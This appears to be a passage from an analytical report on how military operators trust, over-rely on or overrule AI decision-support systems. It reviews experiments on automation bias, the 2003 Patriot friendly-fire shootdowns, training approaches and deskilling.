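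Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception and a likely reason for it in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers when the maze was hard and an explanation made the answer easy to check. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also made people check more. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and an explanation helps when it lowers that effort.

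*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a newer experiment that fits this account. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect ones when the answer came with sources or its explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them something to check.

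All these participants were civilians with little at stake, and military evidence is thinner. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated a planning cell that weighs a strike against the harm to civilians. They assumed that better explanations make people and machines learn faster, so the simulation can't test whether this is true.

A good explanation for the truck might be an outline around the supposed launch rail, which the operator can compare with the footage in seconds. A claim that the enemy plans to attack on Thursday has no visible feature to check. Its explanation would be a chain of inferences, and checking it could take as long as the original analysis. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with assessments of intent, which are the ones officials most want explained.

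### Explaining or testing

The best argument for demanding explainable models is that only a reason can reveal why a detector made a particular decision, such as marking a truck because of the sand underneath. A test measures how often the detector is right on average. Reasons also help investigators after a mistake, and British standards require intelligence analysis to be auditable. A commander can hardly weigh a strike against civilian lives from a score alone. Some computer scientists think the demand requires little sacrifice because they believe engineers can make any software interpretable enough.

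Balis and O'Neill reply that a strict demand for explainability excludes stronger models and that a compelling explanation may be false. Cohen and colleagues also write that advanced capabilities often reduce transparency. Whether it is worth accepting a weaker model to get explanations depends on how many errors the explanations help people catch. Suppose an opaque detector is wrong in 5% of its findings and reviewers catch a fifth of those errors, which leaves 4%. If an explainable detector is wrong in 10%, reviewers have to catch 60% of its errors to reach the same 4%. The experiments give no reason to expect explanations in general to raise the catch rate that much, and Bansal and colleagues' result suggests that they could even lower it.

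Trust in detectors should therefore rest mainly on testing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has moved in this direction with a pilot scheme to accredit models. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* reports that the scheme holds everyone to the same standards of accuracy, precision and locational error. Explanations still help engineers design the tests. For example, if a heat map that has passed Adebayo's check repeatedly highlights the sand, the engineers know to test the detector on grass.

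Testing can't justify as much confidence in assessments of intent, because too few past cases have known answers. Hughes and colleagues recommend formal accreditation too, but conclude that using an uninterpretable model as the sole basis for a strategic decision would pose serious problems for rigour and transparency. Explaining the model would not solve these problems by itself. The commander needs evidence that supports the conclusion independently of the model, such as the intercept, its date and the name of an analyst who has read it.

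## When operators follow the system and when they overrule it

The operator now has the label on the truck, the footage and perhaps an explanation, and she has to decide whether to accept the finding. She could accept a wrong finding and list a fuel tanker as a launcher in the briefing, or reject a correct one and leave out a real launcher.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, even when other available evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone does nothing because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes often preferred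 a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better.

Military writers worry more about operators following a system that is wrong than about operators overruling one that is right, but the second mistake can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the US cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgement.

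An operator can accept a wrong finding without showing automation bias. Suppose the detector is right about 90% of trucks, the operator alone is right about 70%, and she can't tell which of the detector's labels are wrong. She does best to accept them all, including the mistakes. Accepting a wrong label is automation bias if she had other evidence available, such as a second clip of the truck, and ignored it or never opened it.

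### Two rates instead of one

A headquarters can count how often its operators accept the software's findings to see whether they tend to follow or overrule it, but the count doesn't distinguish between the times they were right to accept and the times they were wrong to. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates to separate these cases. Measuring them requires each person to answer alone, then see the machine's advice, then give a final answer.

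- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which she switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which she keeps her answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 1 for an operator who always knew when to defer to the software. Suppose an operator and the software disagree on 80 vehicles. In 50 cases she was wrong and the software was right, and she switches to its answer in 40 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 40/50, or 0.8. In the other 30 she was right and the software was wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 12, so her relative self-reliance is 12/30, or 0.4. She accepts most of the correct recommendations, but she over-relies on the software because she also accepts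 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

Her acceptance rate doesn't show this. She accepted the advice in 58 of the 80 cases, or about 73%, which looks only slightly high because the software was right in 63% of them. A second operator could have the same acceptance rate and do far better.

| | Right advice accepted, of 50 | Wrong advice resisted, of 30 | All advice accepted, of 80 | Right in the end, of 80 |
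|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 40 | 12 | 58 | 52 |
| Second operator | 50 | 22 | 58 | 72 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Someone who rejects everything | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The first operator ends up with only two more right answers than if she had accepted everything without looking.

A realistic value for self-reliance, the rate at which people override wrong AI advice, is 0.4. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40% of trials without explanations and 38% with them. Self-reliance and the rate of accepting right advice can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples were better at accepting right advice than people given feature-based explanations, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people given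 no explanation.

The rates have limits for military use. Calculating them requires someone to know the true answer and the operator to record her own answer before she sees the software's label. Operators who start from the label never record one, so a headquarters couldn't calculate the rates from its ordinary logs. Answering first may also make her more resistant to wrong advice than she is in her normal work. The rates also leave out every case where she and the software made the same mistake from the start, as when the reviewer looked up the clinic in the database that still listed it as a barracks.

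### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of each aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.

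In most test rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, and the participant could change her answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. For AI advice, the rate depended on AI background, Horowitz and Kahn's index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

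The curve is plausible, but there is little evidence for its downward end. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. About half the recommendations were right, so someone who changes answers often will make more good changes as well as more bad ones.

Another problem is that many participants could evidently hardly do the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and no hidden parts, they identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser that has been extensively tested, and the people who did worst in practice did change their answers most. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong followed AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one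 right.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and beliefs about AI. The cadets also showed some evidence of calibrated trust, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5%) as for one described as still in testing (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often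 for both (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't reduce their aversion. The 45% figure is probably far too high, because only about half the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

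A likelier explanation is that the count includes people who had already given the recommended answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials where the AI contradicted the first answer. But their total of 516 cadet trials is very close to the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). If they did count every such round, the experiment gives little evidence about algorithm aversion. The rates of automation bias would be too low for both groups, and more so for the public, because people can't switch to a wrong answer they have already given and the public presumably gave more wrong first answers.

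The difference in automation bias between cadets and the public is still the best evidence on future officers, though its cause is unclear. Cadets are trained in AI and military decisions, and they expect to use such systems. They were also better at the task, answering 77% correctly during practice against the public's 52%, although the analysis adjusts for this. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, but Kahn and colleagues argue that this timing matters little. They accept that they can't prove training caused the difference.

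The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary habit of taking advice.

### Random advice about simulated strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report a more alarming result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

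In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-size robot or a projected image of one. In the second, 423 people did the task online. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know its advice was random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their decisions to fire or hold fire also went against their first identification in 62% and 67% of these cases. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when the robot disagreed, and the drop was larger in the second. How human the robot looked and acted made little difference. People reversed 65% of the time even when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box.

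Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did give the advice more weight than it deserved. But they had little chance to discover this, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect a robot that is right 90% of the time to disagree with them in about four of twelve trials. The random robot disagreed in six, a difference few people would notice.

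Participants also had no way to check the advice, because once the symbol had gone they had only a fading memory of it and no second clip to consult. The study had no human adviser for comparison, and Holbrook and colleagues write that they did not design the task to model real targeting. They found that unsure people will often defer to an adviser with no track record, even when imagining civilian deaths. A targeting cell that gives its operators a few seconds and no second source puts them in uncomfortably similar conditions.

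### What pushes people towards each error

Uncertainty has the clearest effect on whether people follow the system. In the first robot experiment, people who stuck to their answer had been 66% confident in it on average, and those who reversed it had been 49% confident. Those who reversed their answer were no more confident afterwards, so they went along with the robot without being much persuaded.

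People seem to change their answers more often under time pressure and on harder tasks. In the nine-country experiment, they did so three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But these rounds always came last and combined different time limits with more hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

The effect of workload is less predictable, because an overloaded operator may rely on the software or may stop paying attention to it. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator, from which they directed four drones against enemy air defences. The software combined the drones' sensor data into a score for each of five radar sources, and a score above 80% meant the source was a real target, not a decoy. In some missions, participants also had to steer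 around hostile boats. In one of the four missions, participants who reported a heavier workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer sources correctly, but there was no such pattern in the other three.

A system's good record can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Improving a detector may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) compares this with driving. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster and followed other cars more closely than drivers without them, which offset some of the added safety.

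A bad record can reduce people's trust in software, especially if the failures come early. In the F-16 simulator, the software gave only good recommendations in one mission and only bad ones in another. In a third mission, the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, and in a fourth the order was reversed. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.8 in the two missions that began well and 2.4 in the two that began badly. Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchored trust for the rest of the mission. That may be right, but the missions that began badly also contained more bad recommendations than good ones, so some of the difference would have appeared in any order. A fairer test would use equal numbers of good and bad recommendations.

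Earlier experiments found that people check an AI's answers more when a correct answer pays more. In the robot experiments, however, most people gave way to the robot even when imagined deaths were at stake. The imagined deaths did have some effect on the direction of errors, as people who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. An operator who fears blame may therefore be quicker to reject a launcher finding that could lead to a strike than to question the software when it reports no launcher.

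People also trust a machine more when it agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study for a Pentagon research programme on machines that would make battlefield medical decisions alone. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, mostly through Reddit. Participants read short dilemmas and chose which casualty to treat first. They then rated their trust in an artificial decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case.

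Agreement with the machine multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If half of those who disagreed with the machine rated their trust in it above a given level, about 65% of those who agreed would do so. The overall correlation between agreement and trust was weak, at 0.15 in the Reddit group and 0.22 in a smaller group. Trust was also lower without explanations, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Smith and colleagues write that explanations worked best when people already agreed with the machine, but their statistical test showed no clear sign of this.

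The dilemmas had no right answers, so nobody can say whether the extra trust was deserved. Targeting questions usually do have right answers, and agreement between operator and system is a poor guide to them. An operator who trusts the detector because its findings match her own judgment will be most confident when they match, even if both are wrong.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are among the likely future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, how much humans controlled it, who regulated it and how many civilians died. This is called a conjoint experiment, and it can separate the features'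 effects because they vary independently.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers preferred control shared between human and machine (0.68) to full autonomy (0.59), and they trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Regulation raised trust, with little difference between American and international rules. Trust did not depend on which other countries used the technology, even if they were China or Russia.

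These officers seem unlikely to follow a machine blindly. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to a definition of algorithm aversion, though the same officer accepted that AI was a big part of the future. The West Point cadets were also wary. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

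But the officers in the survey rated their trust after reading how many civilians had died, whereas an operator has to decide before anyone knows the result. Their ratings surely reflected, in part, approval or disapproval of the outcome. Lushenko also infers his conclusions about strategic decisions in a war room from scenarios about a technology used by Army forces. He points out that the survey couldn't reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis.

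People's accounts of their own independence also deserve some caution. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who got advice from a robot doubted its moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. Those who followed its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have been sincere, but people swayed by advice can usually find a reason for their decision afterwards.

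### Questionnaires, behaviour and heartbeats

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, and they predict reliance only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, which explains about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The aircraft experiments show a bigger gap between attitude and behaviour. The cadets and the public scored almost the same on a general scale of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

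Most existing questionnaires were also written for civilian automation. The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop better methods, and gave part of the work to the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory in New Jersey. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory studied 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live fire. The soldiers used or discussed armed drones and four-legged robots, which are weapons rather than decision support, but measuring trust in both involves much the same difficulties.

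The laboratory wrote questions that compared the machine with a "battle buddy", such as whether it could provide covering fire or protect a flank. It then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust, the groups should make sense as parts of trust. Three of the four groups made some sense, such as one about the danger of the device. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

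They also spent a month with soldiers during exercises, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they planned, operated the machines and reviewed the results. One live-fire exercise ended because all three drones had broken. Watching what soldiers do after such a failure could be more informative than any rating scale, but the laboratory was still analysing its recordings in 2025.

Behaviour is the most direct evidence of reliance. It can include checking a system's findings as well as accepting or rejecting them. In the F-16 simulator, for instance, participants could open each drone's sensor data to see whether the combined score was justified. An acceptance rate doesn't distinguish operators who check a finding before accepting it from those who accept it unseen, although only those who check are adding anything. Behaviour doesn't reveal motives, however, since people may follow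 a system simply because their unit uses it.

Physiological signals could in principle track trust from moment to moment without interrupting anyone. Eye tracking has the simplest link to reliance, because a person who never looked at the footage can't have checked it. Heart rate is much harder to interpret. In a simulator study by Scielzo and Lin, pilots received messages about whether they had identified a source correctly. Scielzo and Lin compared the pilots' heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after a message with their heart rates at other times. The difference was statistically significant but very small, about a fourteenth of the ordinary variation. Surprise, relief or a hard turn could have caused it as easily as a change in trust. The simulator's metal shell also blocked much of the signal, and Scielzo and Lin describe the result as preliminary.

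Their study also shows that measures of trust can disagree. Participants rated their trust on a tablet during each mission and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The two measures had a correlation of 0.59. Higher questionnaire scores were associated with following more recommendations and making more correct identifications, but the ratings given during missions had no significant link to either. A study that used only one of these measures could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether trust matters for performance.

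### From volunteers to trained crews

In the West Point test, cadets were much better at this identification task than online volunteers, followed wrong advice less and responded more to an adviser's quality. These results weaken one of Horowitz and Kahn's arguments for using the general public, that there was no reason to expect trained personnel to do the task differently. Online volunteers are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a military crew would make mistakes.

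The cadets weren't trained crews either. They were about 22, volunteered through an introductory course, and earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the test, regardless of how well they did. The F-16 study is the only one of these experiments with experienced operators, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours. On a questionnaire, the pilots were more inclined to trust technology than the novices. But each group had only 14 people, and because the pilots were 17 years older on average, age could explain the difference as well as experience could.

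In every group that researchers have tested, people rely on advice when they are uncertain, and soldiers probably do too. The rates measured in experiments are less likely to apply to soldiers, because they depend on skill, the time available and how often the advice is wrong. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. If software errs only once in a hundred findings, the operator's attention may drift long before the error comes. The detector that searched 10,000 sites was wrong in 85% of its findings, and an operator who worked with it for a month might start to dismiss the correct ones.

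These experiments also lasted minutes or, in the simulator, two hours, so none followed people through weeks of routine use, when habits form. The aircraft and robot experiments tested only errors of commission, because everyone in them answered before the advice arrived. They can't show how often operators overlook something because the software didn't flag it.

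## Training the people who use the system

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than online volunteers did, and training may be part of the reason. The effect of training depends largely on what it covers. An operator can learn in an afternoon to open the queue of findings, enlarge the footage and click "accept" or "reject". She could pass a test on those steps without knowing that the detector is right only 40% of the time in haze.

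Balis and O'Neill write that operators and commanders need training and experience in how to trust a system's inputs, process and outputs. So the operator looking at the truck needs to learn at least five things.

| What she has to learn | In the case of the truck | How an instructor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system was built for | The detector labels vehicles and can't tell her whether a strike would harm civilians | Ask a question the detector can't answer and see whether she uses it anyway |
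| Where it fails | It confuses fuel tankers with launchers, especially in haze | Show her ten findings and ask which she would doubt first |
| How reliable it is in present conditions | How many of this week's findings turned out to be correct | Give her a week of checked findings and ask for an estimate |
| How to check a finding | She looks for a second sensor and for the date of the linked record | Plant an outdated record and see whether she notices |
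| When and to whom to object | She calls the owner of the record before the briefing, not after it | Have a senior officer press her to accept a doubtful finding |

Estimating a detector's current reliability takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the detector was right 80% of the time in tests, and staff check 40 of this week's findings against fresh imagery and confirm 26, or 65%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The test figure is outside that range, so something has probably changed. The user also has to know that staff must choose the 40 at random, because if they check only the findings that look wrong, the detector will seem less reliable than it is.

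### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews are the best-documented case of operators who could work a system but hadn't learned when to doubt it. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them by computer, and shows the crew each classification as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. Automatic mode goes beyond decision support, because the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew has to judge whether the computer's classification is right.

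In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two hit friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, within their rules of engagement, killing both men on board.

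The label was wrong because the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many types found around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, so a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Patriot could have queried the aircraft with a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture.

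The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on recognising threats specific to Iraq or spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before anything was fired, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring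 your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, a missile launched once the launchers were ready. It flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, found none, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18.

Commanders had added that standby rule as a safeguard, and it failed because the officer didn't know or didn't remember what the system would do in its current mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since in both cases the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

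### What the crews had been taught

An earlier report by the same psychologist, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), explains how the training got this way. Operational tests had revealed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers didn't fully fix the problem, and neither operator training nor the units' written procedures covered it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army also cut the amount of training and the experience level of its crews. Instructors taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, as a routine to master. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

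Crews had also prepared for heavy missile attack, when trusting the software would make sense, as the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, pointed out. In Iraq there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. This is the same base-rate problem as with the 10,000 sites. Patriot units wrongly shot down an aircraft only once in about 20,000 sorties, but those mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. A crew that had learned to think about base rates would have had a reason to doubt a lone missile symbol on a night when many aircraft were returning.

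How much training was to blame is open to dispute. The British inquiry listed it as one of several contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the faulty transponder and the missing codes. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of the identification equipment first, and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. One of its examples is an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't think crews would go so long without restarting the machine.

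That is a good argument against blaming the operators, and Hawley agrees with much of it. Narrower criteria would have protected the Tornado however badly the Patriot crew had been trained. But there is still a case for better training, because software will always be fielded with some faults, and the crew in Kuwait had a minute in which doubting the system would probably have saved two lives.

After the 2003 incidents, the Army changed its training so that crews now practise similar situations and learn how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar errors kept happening in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately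 trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

### How the Navy trained for Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job at sea as the Army's Patriot does on land, and has comparable automatic and manual modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared how the two services used these systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may well be malfunctioning and advises getting as many other units as possible to look at the contact. It puts the responsibility on the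 sailors and describes their training as never-ending.

This is closer to what an operator needs, since it covers a specific weakness and what to do about it. But the same passage ends with an emergency rule to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. Under that rule, a Navy crew with one minute to decide might also have shot down a Tornado with a dead transponder.

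The Navy had its own disaster, the Vincennes shootdown of 1988, even though Aegis's information was correct. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita take this as evidence that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still fail under extreme stress. That seems right, though the manual they quote dates from three years after the shootdown and may partly reflect it. The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because there were only a few accidents and the two systems faced different conditions. It does show that two organisations can teach people opposite attitudes to similar machines. Neither attitude is calibrated trust. A crew taught to doubt everything will reject correct information, and Patriot's crews couldn't have stopped a salvo of missiles by debating each one.

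The study recommends qualification standards for users, with requalification when the technology requires it. A software update to Maven can change what a detector confuses with a launcher, so an operator's certificate should probably expire when that version of the model is replaced.

### Practising with a system that fails

Letting people experience a system's failures takes more effort than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the effect of such experience in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some of them had experienced rare failures of the aid during training. At some point in the experiment, the aid gave a false recommendation. They measured how much of the relevant information people looked up before acting on a recommendation.

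People generally checked less than they should have. Those who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, though still not everything. The people who followed the false recommendation tended to be those who checked least, but some who checked too little avoided that mistake. This was a small laboratory study, and it didn't test how long the effect lasts. Its measure is still a good one for a headquarters to copy, because checks can be counted before anyone makes a mistake.

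Johnson, Demir and colleagues compared two kinds of training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2023). Thirty teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. In each team, one member was working for the researchers and played an autonomous agent. Some teams learned about the agent's shortcomings, others practised passing information at the right time, and a control group did neither. The researchers caused failures during the missions. Teams that knew the agent's shortcomings reported trust that held up better over time, but they performed no better than the control group. Teams that had practised communicating overcame more of the agent's failures and photographed targets faster.

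Together, the two experiments suggest that people need to rehearse a response to failures as well as know about them. The experiments are also relevant to a concern from the F-16 simulator, where trust was low in missions that began with bad recommendations. If instructors show a new operator several failures on her first morning, she may dismiss the system. Explaining beforehand what goes wrong, and when, could prevent that.

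Instructors also have to decide how often the system should fail during training. Suppose the real detector errs once in 100 findings. A trainee who works through 100 realistic findings has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and she would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So the course has to include errors more often than real work does. Instructors should then tell her the real rate, or she will leave expecting the detector to err much more often than it does.

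There is less evidence on what experienced officers would want from such training. To help design a simulator with autonomous teammates, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 people with military command-and-control experience, all employees of the researchers' own company. The experts wanted a scenario in which teams have to work through a great deal of incoming data to reach complex decisions, and can talk, write and meet face to face, but they didn't insist that it be military. The simulator was modelled on the US military's planned network for linking all its sensors, yet five of the 12 gave some version of "I don't know" when asked how teams in that network are structured. The survey is therefore more useful for designing simulators than for understanding what leads soldiers to trust a system.

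Research on calibration training is also at an early stage. The same report reproduces a 2021 plan that the US National Academies drew up for the Air Force. The plan put research on training people to have accurate expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years away.

### Losing the skill to check

An operator can check the detector's label only if she can tell a launcher from a tanker herself. If she relies on the software to do this for a year, she may get worse at it.

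The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points is striking because the doctors were experienced and it happened within months.

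Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. Nobody assigned patients at random to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups could have differed. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in total, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Most importantly, examinations done with the AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the rate before the tool arrived. Unless the tool made doctors worse while they were using it, something else had probably changed as well.

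The task is similar to an analyst's, since both involve watching moving images for something small and uncommon while software draws boxes around candidates. Analysts could plausibly lose some of their skill too, but the size and speed of the loss in Poland can't be used to predict theirs. Many people who started on Maven in 2026 may also never have learned to do the task unaided, and a before-and-after study wouldn't detect that.

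The military has its own example of skill loss, though it came more from what people practised than from what a machine took over. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing which noted that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened, and this would have gone unnoticed until they had to identify a friendly aircraft.

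One precaution is to have analysts work regularly without the software, on archived footage whose contents are known. This also gives the force a rough measure of their skill. To detect a drop as large as the Polish one reliably, a headquarters would need around 800 clips before and 800 after, so it would have to pool the results of many analysts. Hawley warns that extreme situations, where skill matters most, are also the hardest to simulate.

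### Training in 2026

The US military is giving people AI tools much faster than it is training them. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had over 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 users. The platform had also deployed over 60,000 AI agents.

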